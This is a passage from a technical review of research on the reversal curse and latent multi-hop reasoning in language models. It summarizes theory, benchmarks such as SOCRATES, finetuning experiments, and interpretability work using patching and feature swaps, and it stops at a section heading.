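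The evidence for separate entries is suggestive at best. A linear classifier cannot detect a nonlinear link between the two states, as the researchers acknowledge. The comparison of distances is also a problem, because the forward state is about to produce the target and the reverse state the source, so they would probably differ even if both answers came from shared weights. The experiments that removed a prediction target are stronger evidence, because they show a model can learn to predict one entity from the other without learning the reverse prediction.

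### How masked diffusion connects the two word orders

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, by Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), seems to point the other way, since it argues that shared parameters couple the forward and reverse cases. It starts from a gap in the usual explanation. Hiding A in "A is B" teaches the model to fill in "BLANK is B", but this does not guarantee that it can complete the reverse query, "B is BLANK", where the blank is on the other side.

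They study a model with a single attention layer. At the blank, the model adds up contributions from all the visible tokens. The contribution of B to the score of A is

$$\alpha_{i,j}\, Y_{A,B}$$

where $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the attention that the blank at position $i$ pays to B at position $j$. The number $Y_{A,B}$ measures how strongly B, as an input, supports A as the answer. Many current models encode position only in the queries and keys of attention. The values that attention copies then contain no information about position, so $Y_{A,B}$ is the same wherever B stands.

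The coupling follows in three steps. First, training on "BLANK is B" raises $Y_{A,B}$ and lowers B's support for every other answer. Suppose there are four possible answers, all equally likely at the start, and half of the blank's attention is on B. One step with a learning rate of 1 raises $Y_{A,B}$ by $0.5 \times 0.75 = 0.375$ and lowers B's support for each of the other three answers by $0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.125$.

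The reverse query also has to use the same number. If the blank in "B is BLANK" also gives half its attention to B, then, counting only B's contribution, A's score exceeds the others by 0.25. The probability of A rises from 0.25 to 0.30, although the model has never trained on that word order. If the blank gives B only a tenth of its attention, the probability rises only to about 0.26. The gain therefore depends on whether the model attends to B as strongly when B is on the left as when it is on the right.

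For rotary position encoding, which LLaDA and Dream use, Jeon and colleagues prove that the attention scores in the two arrangements are positively correlated, with an expected correlation of at least 0.337 for distances of up to 50 tokens. The proof relies on an assumption about how keys vary relative to queries, which they call an idealization. Under ALiBi, another position encoding scheme, distance only adds a constant to the score, so the correlation is exactly 1.

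Finally, they compare the gradients of the two losses with respect to B's stored contributions:

$$\langle \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{fwd}}, \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{rev}} \rangle = \alpha^{\text{fwd}} \alpha^{\text{rev}}\, \langle p_{\text{fwd}} - e_A,\; p_{\text{rev}} - e_A \rangle > 0$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{fwd}}$ is the loss on "BLANK is B" and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rev}}$ is the loss on "B is BLANK". The vectors $p$ contain the predicted probabilities, and $e_A$ has a 1 for A and zeros elsewhere. Both differences are negative for A and positive for every other answer, so their product is positive. A small training step that follows these contributions to lower one loss therefore also lowers the other.

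The researchers then trained one-layer models on sequences in which a lowercase letter always came before its uppercase partner, with no reversed examples at all. A next-token model scored zero in the reverse order. The masked diffusion model scored between 34 and 56 percent, depending on sequence length. Changing only the position encoding had the effect that the theory predicts:

| Position encoding | Reverse accuracy, 10 tokens (%) | Reverse accuracy, 20 tokens (%) |
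|---|---|---|
| Learned vector for each position | 11.5 | 27.8 |
| Rotary | 43.1 | 55.7 |
| ALiBi | 99.8 | 99.5 |

If a model learns a vector for each position, information about position enters the attention values, so what the model learns about B at one position transfers less well to another.

### Whether the two accounts conflict

The two accounts use "forward" to mean different things. Coda-Forno and colleagues compare predicting B from A with predicting A from B. Jeon and colleagues compare two ways of predicting A from B, one with B after the blank and one with B before it. In their notation, the forward fact uses $Y_{B,A}$ and the reverse uses $Y_{A,B}$, which are separate numbers. Masked training on a single sentence can train both, because it sometimes hides B and sometimes hides A. The model uses the same entry for the reverse prediction in both word orders.

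The theory agrees with the finding of two entries and also explains the experiments with missing targets. If training never hides A, it never raises $Y_{A,B}$, and reversal fails. If training never hides B, it never raises $Y_{B,A}$, and forward recall fails even in the trained word order.

In the one-layer theory, B supports A whatever the rest of the sentence says. Coda-Forno and colleagues checked for this by putting the target in the source's place. After "femp are more dangerous than glon", they asked what glon are more dangerous than, and the models never answered "femp". This result suggests that trained models use the relation in a way that the one-layer theory leaves out. The models also made no errors of this kind on the simple reversal data, but that is weak evidence because every entity there has its own correct answer for every relation.

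BERT also has a different training objective from the masked diffusion models that the theory covers, and it uses learned position vectors instead of relative position encodings. Learned position vectors transferred poorly in the one-layer test. BERT-Large may have done well on the celebrities because its training data also included half of the facts in reverse.

### Reversal in large diffusion models

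Large diffusion models show the predicted pattern, though less strongly. After Jeon and colleagues finetuned LLaDA and Dream on parent-child statements in one order, the models scored 44 to 54 percent on the reverse queries, while three autoregressive models, including Qwen-3.5 4B, scored 0.5 to 16 percent. In LLaDA and Dream, the attention scores for the two word orders were positively correlated, and their gradients pointed in similar directions. These measurements are consistent with the theory, but the researchers did not intervene on the shared storage in the large models to test whether it causes the improvement.

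He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DiffER*, emphasize that the diffusion models still do much worse in the reverse direction. They trained LLaDA on 1,513 statements of the form "A's parent is B". The model then correctly answered 92.0 percent of questions asking for A's parent, but only 46.7 percent of those asking for B's child and 24.9 percent of those asking whose parent B is.

Part of this drop has causes other than direction. The question "Whose child is A?" has the same answer as "Who is A's parent?" and also runs from A to B, yet LLaDA answered only 24.5 percent of these questions correctly. So the model had trouble with the change from "parent" to "child", or with the new wording, as well as with reversal. The theory of masked diffusion does not explain how a model learns that two relations are inverses. He and colleagues also attribute 27 percent of the errors to names that the model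 only partly restored. Their remedy, which includes hiding each name as a whole, raised accuracy on questions about B's child from 46.7 to only 49.8 percent.

### Relations that run both ways

A different approach keeps ordinary left-to-right models and makes the training data much more connected. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, trained models with 206 million parameters from scratch on 1,000 invented families. Each family has ten members, described by 36 facts that use eight relations such as husband, mother and son. The training data included every fact for half of the families. For the other half, it left out the father and mother facts, so the models had to infer them from other facts, such as who a man's sons were.

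All 27 models, three at each of nine levels of weight decay, learned the training facts perfectly. Every model with weight decay below 1.0 did poorly on the missing relations. Higher levels made success possible but did not guarantee it, since some models reached nearly perfect accuracy while others that differed only in random seed failed.

Kim and colleagues then looked for a mathematical form that could represent a relation in both directions. They fitted a matrix $M_r$ for each relation so that

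$$f_r(s, o) = s^{\top} M_r\, o$$

is close to 1 when the fact is true and close to 0 when it is false. The vectors $s$ and $o$ are the hidden states at the two people's names. This form is called *bilinear* because it is linear in each vector separately. Reversing it requires no new information, because $s^{\top} M_r\, o = o^{\top} M_r^{\top} s$. If $M$ represents "husband", its transpose represents "wife".

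In a model that had learned to reverse, the fitted matrices identified the right person in families left out of the fitting more than 95 percent of the time in middle layers 6 to 9. Guessing among the possible people in the same family would be right 33 percent of the time. In a model that had failed to reverse, accuracy stayed low in every layer. Two simpler forms, a linear map like the one Hernandez and colleagues used and a fixed shift from one person to the other, fit neither model well.

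The researchers also report that the transpose of the "husband" matrix works for "wife", and that the product of the matrices for "husband" and "mother" works for "father". The transpose result adds little because every husband in the data has a matching wife, so fitting the two relations separately should give matrices that are transposes of each other, whatever the model has learned. The product result is more informative because the fitting procedure does not guarantee it.

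Editing provides the best evidence that the two directions are connected. The researchers finetuned one MLP layer to give a woman a different husband from the same family. Models that could reverse and models that could not both learned the new fact. The new husband's wife and the children's father usually changed to match in the models that could reverse, but almost never in the others. ROME's edits to GPT-2 XL did not change the reverse fact. Across models, the fit of the bilinear form strongly predicted how far the edits spread ($R^2 = 0.939$), though some of that correlation may reflect the division between models that learned to reverse and models that did not.

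Because all the families have the same shape, these models may be working out each person's place in the family tree and reading missing relations from it, rather than reversing single facts. That would be a shared representation, since the model would use the same set of positions to answer both the forward and the reverse question. But it depends on many related facts about the same people, and a model that learns one description of an invented celebrity has no related facts to use. Kim and colleagues did not test whether large pretrained models store any of their knowledge in this form.

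For isolated facts, the evidence favors the view that the model stores a second entry for the reverse direction. Masked language modeling and masked finetuning both fail when training omits the reverse prediction. Reverse training supplies that prediction directly, and its results depend on the exact order of the reversed words, which would be surprising if the model had formed a single representation of the fact. Masked diffusion can create the second entry without reversed text and use it in either word order. Changing a fact in one direction has been shown to change it in the other only in the family-tree models. Coda-Forno and colleagues did not edit their models this way, and doing so would test their conclusion more directly than comparing hidden states.

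## Whether models answer two-hop questions without shortcuts

A two-hop question, such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?", requires a model to combine two forward facts, but not to reverse either one. Models sometimes answer correctly without a chain of thought, but a correct answer alone is weak evidence that they combined the two facts.

Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, describe two ways a model can answer a two-hop question without reasoning through both hops. In a *subject-object shortcut*, the model links the first entity directly to the answer because the two often appear together in its training text. Many texts about "Imagine" mention Yoko Ono, so the title alone may suggest her name. In a *relation-object shortcut*, the model can get the answer from the wording of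 the question alone. Their example asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, which hosted the 1984 Games. A model could also reach it from Johansson's nationality, or because "United States" often follows "the country of".

Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ju and coauthors, which found that shortcuts correlate with how often the first entity and the answer appear together in text. The study also found that shortcuts can make knowledge editing fail on two-hop questions. For example, if someone edits a model to change a song's performer, the model may still name the old performer's spouse when asked who the performer's spouse is, if it relies on a shortcut.

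### The compositionality gap

Wrong answers can mislead too, because the model may simply not know one of the facts. Press and coauthors dealt with this in 2023 by counting only questions for which a model could state both facts when asked about them separately. The *compositionality gap*, which Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, also use as their starting point, is the share of these questions that the model still gets wrong:

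$$\text{gap} = \frac{N(\text{both facts known, two-hop answer wrong})}{N(\text{both facts known})}$$

If a model can recall both facts for 100 two-hop questions but answers only 60 of those questions correctly, the gap is 40 percent. Shortcuts make the gap look smaller than it is.

Yang and colleagues searched Dolma, a public collection of about 4.4 billion documents, for possible shortcuts to the questions in Press and coauthors' dataset. The questions ask for facts such as the currency or calling code of a celebrity's country. For 85 percent of them, the celebrity and the answer appeared together in at least one document. Shortcuts were therefore possible for these questions, but the search doesn't show whether any model used them. Some of the matches are probably coincidences, because certain questions ask for a country's rounded latitude, and a number that small can appear in a document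 about a celebrity for unrelated reasons.

### Removing the shortcuts

Yang and colleagues built a test called SOCRATES in which neither shortcut should work. They took pairs of linked facts from Wikidata, a public database, and chose combinations that people rarely write about, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a certain person was born. They dropped questions like the one about Johansson, where the answer is also the person's own country. They also dropped names that give away the bridge entity, such as "University of Washington", which suggests the United States. To find these, they had two older models guess the country from each name. They removed the names for which either model guessed correctly, but kept Natalie Portman, who was born in Israel.

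Next, they searched about 4.8 billion documents and removed every question whose first entity and answer appeared in the same document, under any of their names. The documents came from six public training collections, because most developers do not release their own training data. The final test has 7,232 questions.

The last controls apply to each model separately. The researchers repeat the question with the first entity replaced by "the person" or "the university", and then with the whole first hop removed. If the model answers the original question correctly but also gets one of these versions right, it may have guessed, so they leave the question out. They also exclude answers in which the model lists several candidates or writes the bridge entity first. *Latent composability* is the model's success rate on what remains:

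$$\text{latent composability} = \frac{N(\text{both facts known, two-hop answer right})}{N(\text{both facts known})}$$

Apart from the exclusions, this is one minus the compositionality gap. The guessing filter is strict enough to discard some genuine successes. Qwen 2 72B correctly named Albert Einstein as the physics laureate in the year the actress Turid Balke was born, but it also named Einstein when the prompt contained no year. It therefore received no credit, even though it may have combined the facts correctly.

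The researchers tested 41 models, and the two best gave these results:

| Model | All questions (%) | Country as bridge (%) | Year as bridge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.4 | 82.6 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4o | 7.6 | 84.5 | 5.7 |

The overall scores are low because 6,975 of the questions have a year as the bridge entity, while only 166 have a country. The same models would have scored well on latent reasoning if the mix had been reversed. The country score also reflects mostly one kind of question, since 123 of the 166 ask for a national anthem.

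With a chain of thought, GPT-4o reached 92.8 percent overall, and scores varied much less between types of bridge entity. Without a chain of thought, model size helped only slightly. GPT-4o outscored the smaller GPT-4o mini by 6.7 percentage points on questions where both models knew the facts. The controls mattered more than size, as the models' average score was about three times as high on a similar mix of questions without them.

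The clearest evidence that a model can combine facts that never appeared together in its training data comes from OLMo 7B. Its developers released the training data in the order it was used, so Yang and colleagues could check every sequence rather than search a substitute corpus. They found 110 questions for which the model could recall both facts at some point in training, the first entity and the answer had never appeared together in the data, and the model did not appear to be guessing. It answered 13 of these correctly at some point, and in 12 of those cases it began to do so only after it had learned both facts.

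### Countries and years

A flaw in the filtering is unlikely to explain why composability is so much higher for countries than for years. When Yang and colleagues also excluded country questions whose first entity and answer appeared together anywhere in Google Search, composability fell by only 3 percent of its value on average. They could calculate this for only five models because the extra filter left too few questions for the others.

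They suggest that pretraining text may combine facts about countries more often than facts about years. In finetuning studies, models trained to combine some facts get better at combining others, and ordinary text might have a similar effect. They acknowledge that nobody has tested this explanation for pretraining.

Part of the difference may come from the first hop. The researchers applied Patchscopes to Mistral 7B and could decode the bridge entity from the end of its description more often when it was a country than when it was a year. The model may therefore often fail to work out the year, or may represent it in a form that Patchscopes cannot decode. Locating each hop in the network requires separate evidence from patching.

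Claude 3.5 Sonnet did no better when the researchers told it to think step by step without writing anything down and reminded it to use the person's birth year. It scored 6.1 percent. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it usually succeeded, and 96 percent of its remaining errors involved a wrong bridge entity, in this case the birth year. It rarely had trouble with the second fact once it had written the right year.

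### Two invented facts

Filtering makes shortcuts unlikely but cannot rule them out. Balesni and colleagues instead finetuned models on invented facts, so the answers could not have appeared in the pretraining data. The facts form chains. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 chains, the training data contained the two facts and the two-hop question, answered both with and without a chain of thought. For another 243, it contained only the two facts, in separate documents. The researchers then tested the models on two-hop questions about this second group, such as where Russ's spouse was born.

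Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o all learned the single facts and could usually combine them when using a chain of thought. Without one, they answered at chance level. For Llama and Qwen, the researchers also compared the loss on the right city with the loss on a random city from the test. The two losses stayed nearly identical throughout training, so the right answer was no more probable than a wrong one, as Berglund and colleagues had found for reversed facts.

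There is good evidence that the order in which the model stores the two facts is not the whole explanation for its failure. The second fact has to be in a higher layer than the first, but if the facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by luck, and accuracy should be near 50 percent rather than at chance. The researchers also forced the right order in Llama by training only layers 0 to 12 on the first facts and only layers 12 to 24 on the second, and accuracy stayed at chance. This second result is less conclusive because training in stages also made the model worse at recalling single facts.

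Another experiment added a training signal that rewarded Llama for representing the bridge entity at layer 10, at the end of the phrase describing that entity. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones, so the experiment could not test whether having the bridge entity at that point would have been enough for the model to answer correctly.

### When finetuned models succeed

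Balesni and colleagues found two changes to the training setup that let Llama 3 8B answer some questions. They did not try either on GPT-4o.

The first was to put both facts of a chain in the same training document. Llama then scored above zero on two-hop questions without a chain of thought. Placing details about the couple's height and hobbies between the two facts made little difference. With facts about ten other couples in between, accuracy fell to chance, though the loss remained slightly better than chance. This success is weak evidence of reasoning. Balesni and colleagues point out that a model that reads about Russ and Showing in one document can learn a direct link between them, and SOCRATES excludes questions for this reason.

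For the second change, the researchers invented only the first fact. For instance, they taught Llama that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favorite language. Llama had learned in pretraining that Martin Odersky created Scala, but no training text could have connected him with an invented person. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model recalled the invented fact more than 99 percent of the time and the natural one about 65 percent of the time. It answered about 20 percent of the two-hop questions correctly, which is roughly 30 percent of those for which it could recall both facts, assuming the errors are spread evenly.

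This result is much harder to explain by a shortcut. The test restricted Llama to words that were answers to some question in the set, which makes guessing easier, but its loss on the right answers was also well below its loss on random ones. A few names may have hinted at the answer. In one example from the paper, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, whose second surname is Finnish, was born in Finland, but her name gives no clue to her favorite programming language.

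The first version of the paper was titled "The Two-Hop Curse", which suggested a general inability like the reversal curse. That title no longer fit once experiments showed that Llama could combine an invented fact with a natural one. Balesni and colleagues now warn that experiments with only invented facts can make models look less capable than they are, just as shortcuts can make them look more capable.

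The researchers have no explanation for the difference. Preliminary experiments ruled out the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the use of paraphrases. Models can use finetuned facts in latent reasoning at least sometimes, because the successful questions each relied on one. But that fact always came first, so these questions don't show whether a model can use a finetuned fact for the second hop.

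### Newer models

Most of the models in these two studies date from 2024. In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, published a test of newer models on facts they had learned in pretraining:

| Model | Two-hop (%) | Three-hop (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 34 |

No model did clearly better than chance on four-hop questions.

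In most of the questions, the first fact produces a number and the second fact uses it. One asks which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. He died at 86, so the answer is radon. Others turn the number into a year and ask who won a Nobel Prize or an Academy Award. Others ask which US state was the 35th to join the union and what its motto is.

Greenblatt chose templates with so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would be right less than 5 percent of the time, and he applied the same rule to the intermediate answers. He also avoided phrases such as "17th US president", which texts use so often for Andrew Johnson that recognizing him hardly counts as a separate hop. Unlike Yang and colleagues, he did not search training text for passages containing both the first entity and the answer, so some direct associations may remain. They are unlikely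 to explain most of the rise since GPT-4, because older models could have learned many of them too.

Numbers were also the hardest bridge entities in SOCRATES, where the best models of 2024 scored about 6 percent when the bridge was a year. The two tests are not directly comparable, but Gemini 3 Pro's score of 60 percent makes it doubtful that the earlier result reflected a fixed limit. The newest models Greenblatt tested are from late 2025, and later ones may do better, although Claude Opus 4.5 scored lower than Opus 4.

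The scores in the table for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro include help from *filler tokens*. After each question, the prompt counted from 1 to 300 before the model had to answer:

| Model | Questions | Without filler (%) | With filler (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Two-hop | 17 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Three-hop | 5 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Two-hop | 46 | 60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Three-hop | 18 | 34 |

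Repeating the question several times worked about as well. Both methods give the model more token positions at which to compute before it answers, but no intermediate answer, so this still counts as latent reasoning. Repetition also lets the early tokens of the second copy attend to the whole question, which the causal mask prevents when the question appears only once. Neither method adds layers, so the model still has to complete both hops within the same depth.

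The Gemini figures are less certain because Google does not let users turn off the model's reasoning. Greenblatt worked around this by starting the answer for the model, limiting its length to 20 tokens and marking as wrong any response that included reasoning. He puts the chance that hidden reasoning significantly inflated the results at a little under 10 percent. The near-chance scores on four-hop questions support his view, since hidden reasoning should have raised them.

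A related experiment by Greenblatt compared recalling two separate facts with using one answer to find the next. When he asked for the sum of two recalled numbers, such as someone's age at death and the atomic number of an element, Opus 4.5 was right 85.7 percent of the time. When he asked for the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, its accuracy fell to 7.3 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 89 to 36 percent. The two sets of questions used slightly different facts, but naming the element requires only one more familiar fact once the model has the sum. Opus 4.5 can apparently recall two separate facts much more easily than it can use a result it has just computed to look up another fact.

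### Both facts in the prompt

If models had trouble only with facts stored in their weights, stating both facts in the prompt should solve the problem, as it does for the reversal curse. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) tested this on models of up to 8 billion parameters that he had trained from scratch, mostly on a trillion tokens of filtered web text. Each prompt gave the birth years of three people, then stated that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three. The model had to give the birth year of someone in the second group. Picking one of the three years at random gives 33.3 percent accuracy.

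Nearly all the models scored within 5 points of that level. Only the transformers with 8 billion parameters did better, at about 50 percent, which is what a model would score if it followed the link in a quarter of cases and guessed in the rest. Most of this advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. Every model scored at least 99 percent when a similar short prompt stated the requested birth year directly, so the models could find a fact in the prompt but mostly could not use one fact to find another.

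Allen-Zhu tested these models straight after pretraining, before any training on instructions or reasoning, so the result does not cover finished chat models. Balesni and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B Instruct answered some two-hop questions when its prompt contained the two relevant facts mixed with facts about ten other chains. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 complete tables of the facts for each hop. When he also repeated the question and the tables, the model answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and more than 75 percent of the four-hop ones.

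Reversal seems to need much less capability when the fact is in the prompt, since even the 350-million-parameter GPT-3 model managed it. Allen-Zhu's models were up to 20 times larger and still mostly failed to follow a single link between two stated facts, although, unlike GPT-3, they had no worked examples. So difficulty recalling facts from the weights cannot be the only reason models fail two-hop questions, at least at this size.

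## The two-hop pathway found by patching, and how a late first hop breaks it

When a model answers a two-hop question without writing out the middle step, it seems to work in stages, at different tokens and depths. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the hidden state at the last token of "Imagine" comes to encode John Lennon in the lower layers. Attention then carries information to the final token, "is", where higher layers retrieve Yoko Ono. Experiments that read and patched hidden states support this outline in models from 4 billion parameters up to Claude Opus 4.5. It is less clear why the process so often fails. The best-known explanation is that the first hop finishes too late, but this does not fit all the failures.

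### Recall of the bridge entity

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested each hop separately in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. At the end of the phrase that describes him, they applied the logit lens and recorded the log-probability of $e$, the first token of his name:

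$$\mathrm{EntRec}(x^{\ell}) = \log \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, \mathrm{LayerNorm}(x^{\ell})\big)_{e}$$

To test the first hop, they compared this score with the score for a prompt that describes someone else, such as one with "Thriller" instead of "Superstition". If the model works out who the singer is, the score should be higher for "Superstition". By chance it would be higher half the time. In the best layer, it was higher for 71 percent of prompts in the smallest model, 72 percent in the middle one and 78 percent in the largest. When they changed the relation instead of the song, to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'", the figures were 63, 64 and 76 percent.

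For the second hop, they asked whether stronger recall of Wonder would bring the model's answer closer to what it says about his mother when the prompt names him. They calculated the effect of a small step in the direction that raises the recall score fastest:

$$\hat{x}^{\ell} = x^{\ell} + \alpha\, \nabla_{x^{\ell}} \mathrm{EntRec}(x^{\ell})$$

The step counted as a success if it made the output probabilities more similar to those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", so the test works even when the model is wrong about who his mother is. The success rates were 64, 65 and 61 percent. The evidence for the second hop was therefore weaker than for the first, and it did not get stronger with model size.

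In the 7-billion-parameter model, both tests succeeded for at most 46 percent of prompts. That is well above the 25 percent expected from two coin flips, but almost exactly the product of the two tests' separate success rates. A successful first hop therefore didn't make a successful second hop noticeably more likely.

These averages combine types of question with very different results. When the prompt identified a country by its national anthem and asked for its president, the first-hop test succeeded for 92 to 100 percent of prompts when the anthem was changed, and the second-hop test succeeded for 82 to 89 percent. Countries were also the easiest bridge entities in the SOCRATES test.

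The first-hop test counts any rise in the score, so it can succeed even when Wonder's name is still far down the list. It also gives little information about when the first hop happens. In the smallest model, the clearest evidence for the first hop came from layer 31, at the top of the network, where no layers remain to look up his mother. If the model uses the bridge entity, it must represent him in an earlier layer, in a state that the logit lens decodes poorly.

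### Where each stage takes place

Biran and colleagues looked for the two-hop pathway with Patchscopes, which can decode hidden states. They built 82,020 two-hop queries from Wikidata and tested six models: Llama 2 7B and 13B, Llama 3 8B and 70B, and Pythia 6.9B and 12B. To limit shortcuts, they dropped a query such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" if a model could still answer it without the source ("The spouse of the performer is") or without the first relation ("The spouse of Imagine is"). For each model, they then sampled 172 to 656 queries that it answered correctly, and 202 to 595 that it got wrong although it could answer each hop separately.

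The researchers took the state at the end of the first phrase from every layer, inserted it into every layer of the inspection prompt, and generated three continuations each time. They found the bridge entity in 46 to 75 percent of correctly answered queries. It first appeared, on average, between layers 5 and 9 in the five smaller models and at layer 27 of 80 in Llama 3 70B. States from the lower layers yielded the entity's name after further processing. States from the upper layers mostly yielded it only when they were inserted after the final layer, which is roughly what the logit lens does. This explains why the logit lens detects the entity so much later.

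The answer appears at the final token. Patchscopes detected it there in 71 to 86 percent of correctly answered queries. It first appeared at around layers 13 to 17 in the smaller models and around layer 31 in the largest.

Biran and colleagues used three signals to test whether information travels between the two tokens. They blocked attention from "is" to "Imagine" and checked whether the answer changed, looked for the bridge entity in what each layer adds at "is", and searched for it there with Patchscopes. At least one signal was positive in 78 to 97 percent of correctly answered queries, mostly in the middle layers. Only the blocking experiment shows that the model needs the information, and the combined figure does not show how many cases depend on that information.

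In Llama 3 8B, on average, the bridge entity appears at layer 9 of 32, information moves at layer 10, and the answer appears between layers 13 and 14. At "is" itself, however, the answer appears before the bridge entity in three of the six models, which is hard to reconcile with a strict sequence.

The last step may also differ from ordinary recall. In GPT-2 XL, mainly attention heads extracted the answers to single-hop questions. In all six models here, the MLP layers at the final token ranked the eventual answer first more often than attention did. This may be because the model has to look up facts about Lennon at the final token, whereas in single-hop questions the MLP layers do this at the name itself.

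### A first hop that finishes too late

Biran and colleagues propose that models fail two-hop questions because they have to use different layers for the two lookups. For example, to name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", a model must first identify the performer as John Lennon. If it does so only in a layer above those that store Lennon's marriage, it can no longer look up his spouse.

The researchers tested this idea with *back-patching*, which copies a state from a higher layer into a lower layer at the same token. Suppose the state at "Imagine" encodes Lennon at layer 12. The researchers save that state, run the same prompt again and insert it at layer 4. The layers above 4 can then process Lennon as if the prompt had named him. The method adds no outside knowledge to the model and doesn't require the researchers to know the bridge entity.

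They tried the method separately at the end of the first phrase and at the final token, with every combination of a higher source layer and a lower target layer. An error counted as repaired if at least one combination produced the right answer:

| Model | First hop appears, right answers (layer) | First hop appears, wrong answers (layer) | Repaired at end of first phrase (%) | Repaired at final token (%) |
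|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41 | 42 |
| Llama 2 13B | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32 | 36 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39 | 47 |
| Llama 3 70B | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57 | 58 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66 | 56 |
| Pythia 12B | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63 | 62 |

These results show that, for many of the questions the model gets wrong, its own states and weights are enough to produce the right answer if some layers run again on what it has already computed.

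The repair rates are hard to interpret beyond that, because the researchers chose the layers after seeing which ones worked. A 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs of layers, and an 80-layer model has 3,160. If each attempt had a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the right answer by luck, and the attempts were independent, 496 of them would repair 39 percent of the errors. Neighboring layers behave alike, so real attempts are not independent and the share repaired by luck would be lower. Still, a repair rate should be compared with the rate from equally many arbitrary disturbances, not with zero. Biran and colleagues do not offer back-patching as a practical method, because nobody can tell in advance which pair will work for a given question.

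The same scoring rule explains why the models kept 100 percent of their correct answers, since an answer counted as kept if at least one combination left it intact.

The successes form a pattern that luck alone would not produce. In Llama 2 13B, back-patching at the final token worked best when it moved a state from the upper layers to the lower ones, as expected if the lower layers hold facts that the upper ones lack. For back-patching at the end of the first phrase, the best source layers were low, around where the first hop takes place. Biran and colleagues interpret this as giving the model a better chance to finish the first hop. That would fix a different problem, one that could occur even if the upper layers held the second fact.

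The timing gives the hypothesis only mixed support. The first hop appears later in wrong answers in four of the six models, though by only a fifth of a layer in Llama 2 7B. In the other two, the order is reversed. Pythia 6.9B, one of those two, had the highest repair rate at the end of the first phrase, although its first hop finishes early. The averages also leave out every query in which Patchscopes never found the bridge entity.

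In five of the six models, information also seems to move to the final token earlier when the answer is wrong. In Llama 3 8B, it moves at layer 7 on average, before the bridge entity usually appears. The model may therefore pass information on before it has identified the performer. However, for wrong answers the researchers counted any change in the generated text as an effect of blocking attention. This looser criterion could make the movement seem earlier than it is.

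### Moving the bridge entity by hand

A more direct repair is to put the bridge entity where a single-hop question would have it. Ghandeharioun and colleagues did this in Vicuna 13B with prompts such as "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script". They processed the two halves of the prompt so that neither could attend to the other. They then replaced the state at "of" in "The current CEO of" with the state at the end of "the company that created Visual Basic Script". If that state encodes Microsoft, the model only has to name the company's CEO.

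The model could answer both single-hop questions for only 46 of 1,104 queries. It got 9 of these 46 right with the plain prompt and 23, or 50 percent, with the moved state. The improvement again depends on choosing the layers afterwards, because success with any pair of source and target layers counted, while the plain prompt allowed only one attempt.

Asking the model to think step by step gave 35.7 percent, but this is not a fair measure of what a chain of thought can do, because the model had only 20 tokens to reason and answer. The figure must also come from a different number of cases than 46, since no whole number of cases out of 46 gives 35.7 percent.

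### Swapping the bridge entity

Researchers test whether the model normally relies on the bridge entity by replacing it with another one and checking whether the answer changes to match.

In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) did this at the final token. One of their prompts asks for the official currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located. If the model looks up the currency of the country represented at that token, replacing France with China should make it answer "renminbi". These swaps succeeded 85 percent of the time in Llama 3 8B Instruct and 97 percent of the time in Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. They also replaced the second relation, so that the model should name France's capital instead of its currency. This worked only about 55 percent of the time, so the relation may be harder to isolate in a single state.

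The best-known swap comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey and coauthors at Anthropic. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They approximated the model with a network of *features*, units that each tend to respond to one recognizable concept, and traced how the features influence one another. One path ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and another ran directly from Dallas to Austin, so a real two-step computation and a shortcut both contributed to the answer. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the model's answer changed to Sacramento.

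Similar experiments on an open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, separate the two hops clearly. *ADAG* (2026) sorts the parts of the model that contribute to an answer into groups and intervenes on one group at a time. On the Dallas question, intervening on most groups left the probability of "Austin" at around 95 percent. Intervening on a group labeled "Dallas Texas" lowered it to 53 percent and raised the probability of "Oklahoma" to 22 percent. Intervening on a group associated with capital cities raised the probability of "Texas" to 93 percent, as if the model had stopped after the first hop.

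### Swaps in newer models

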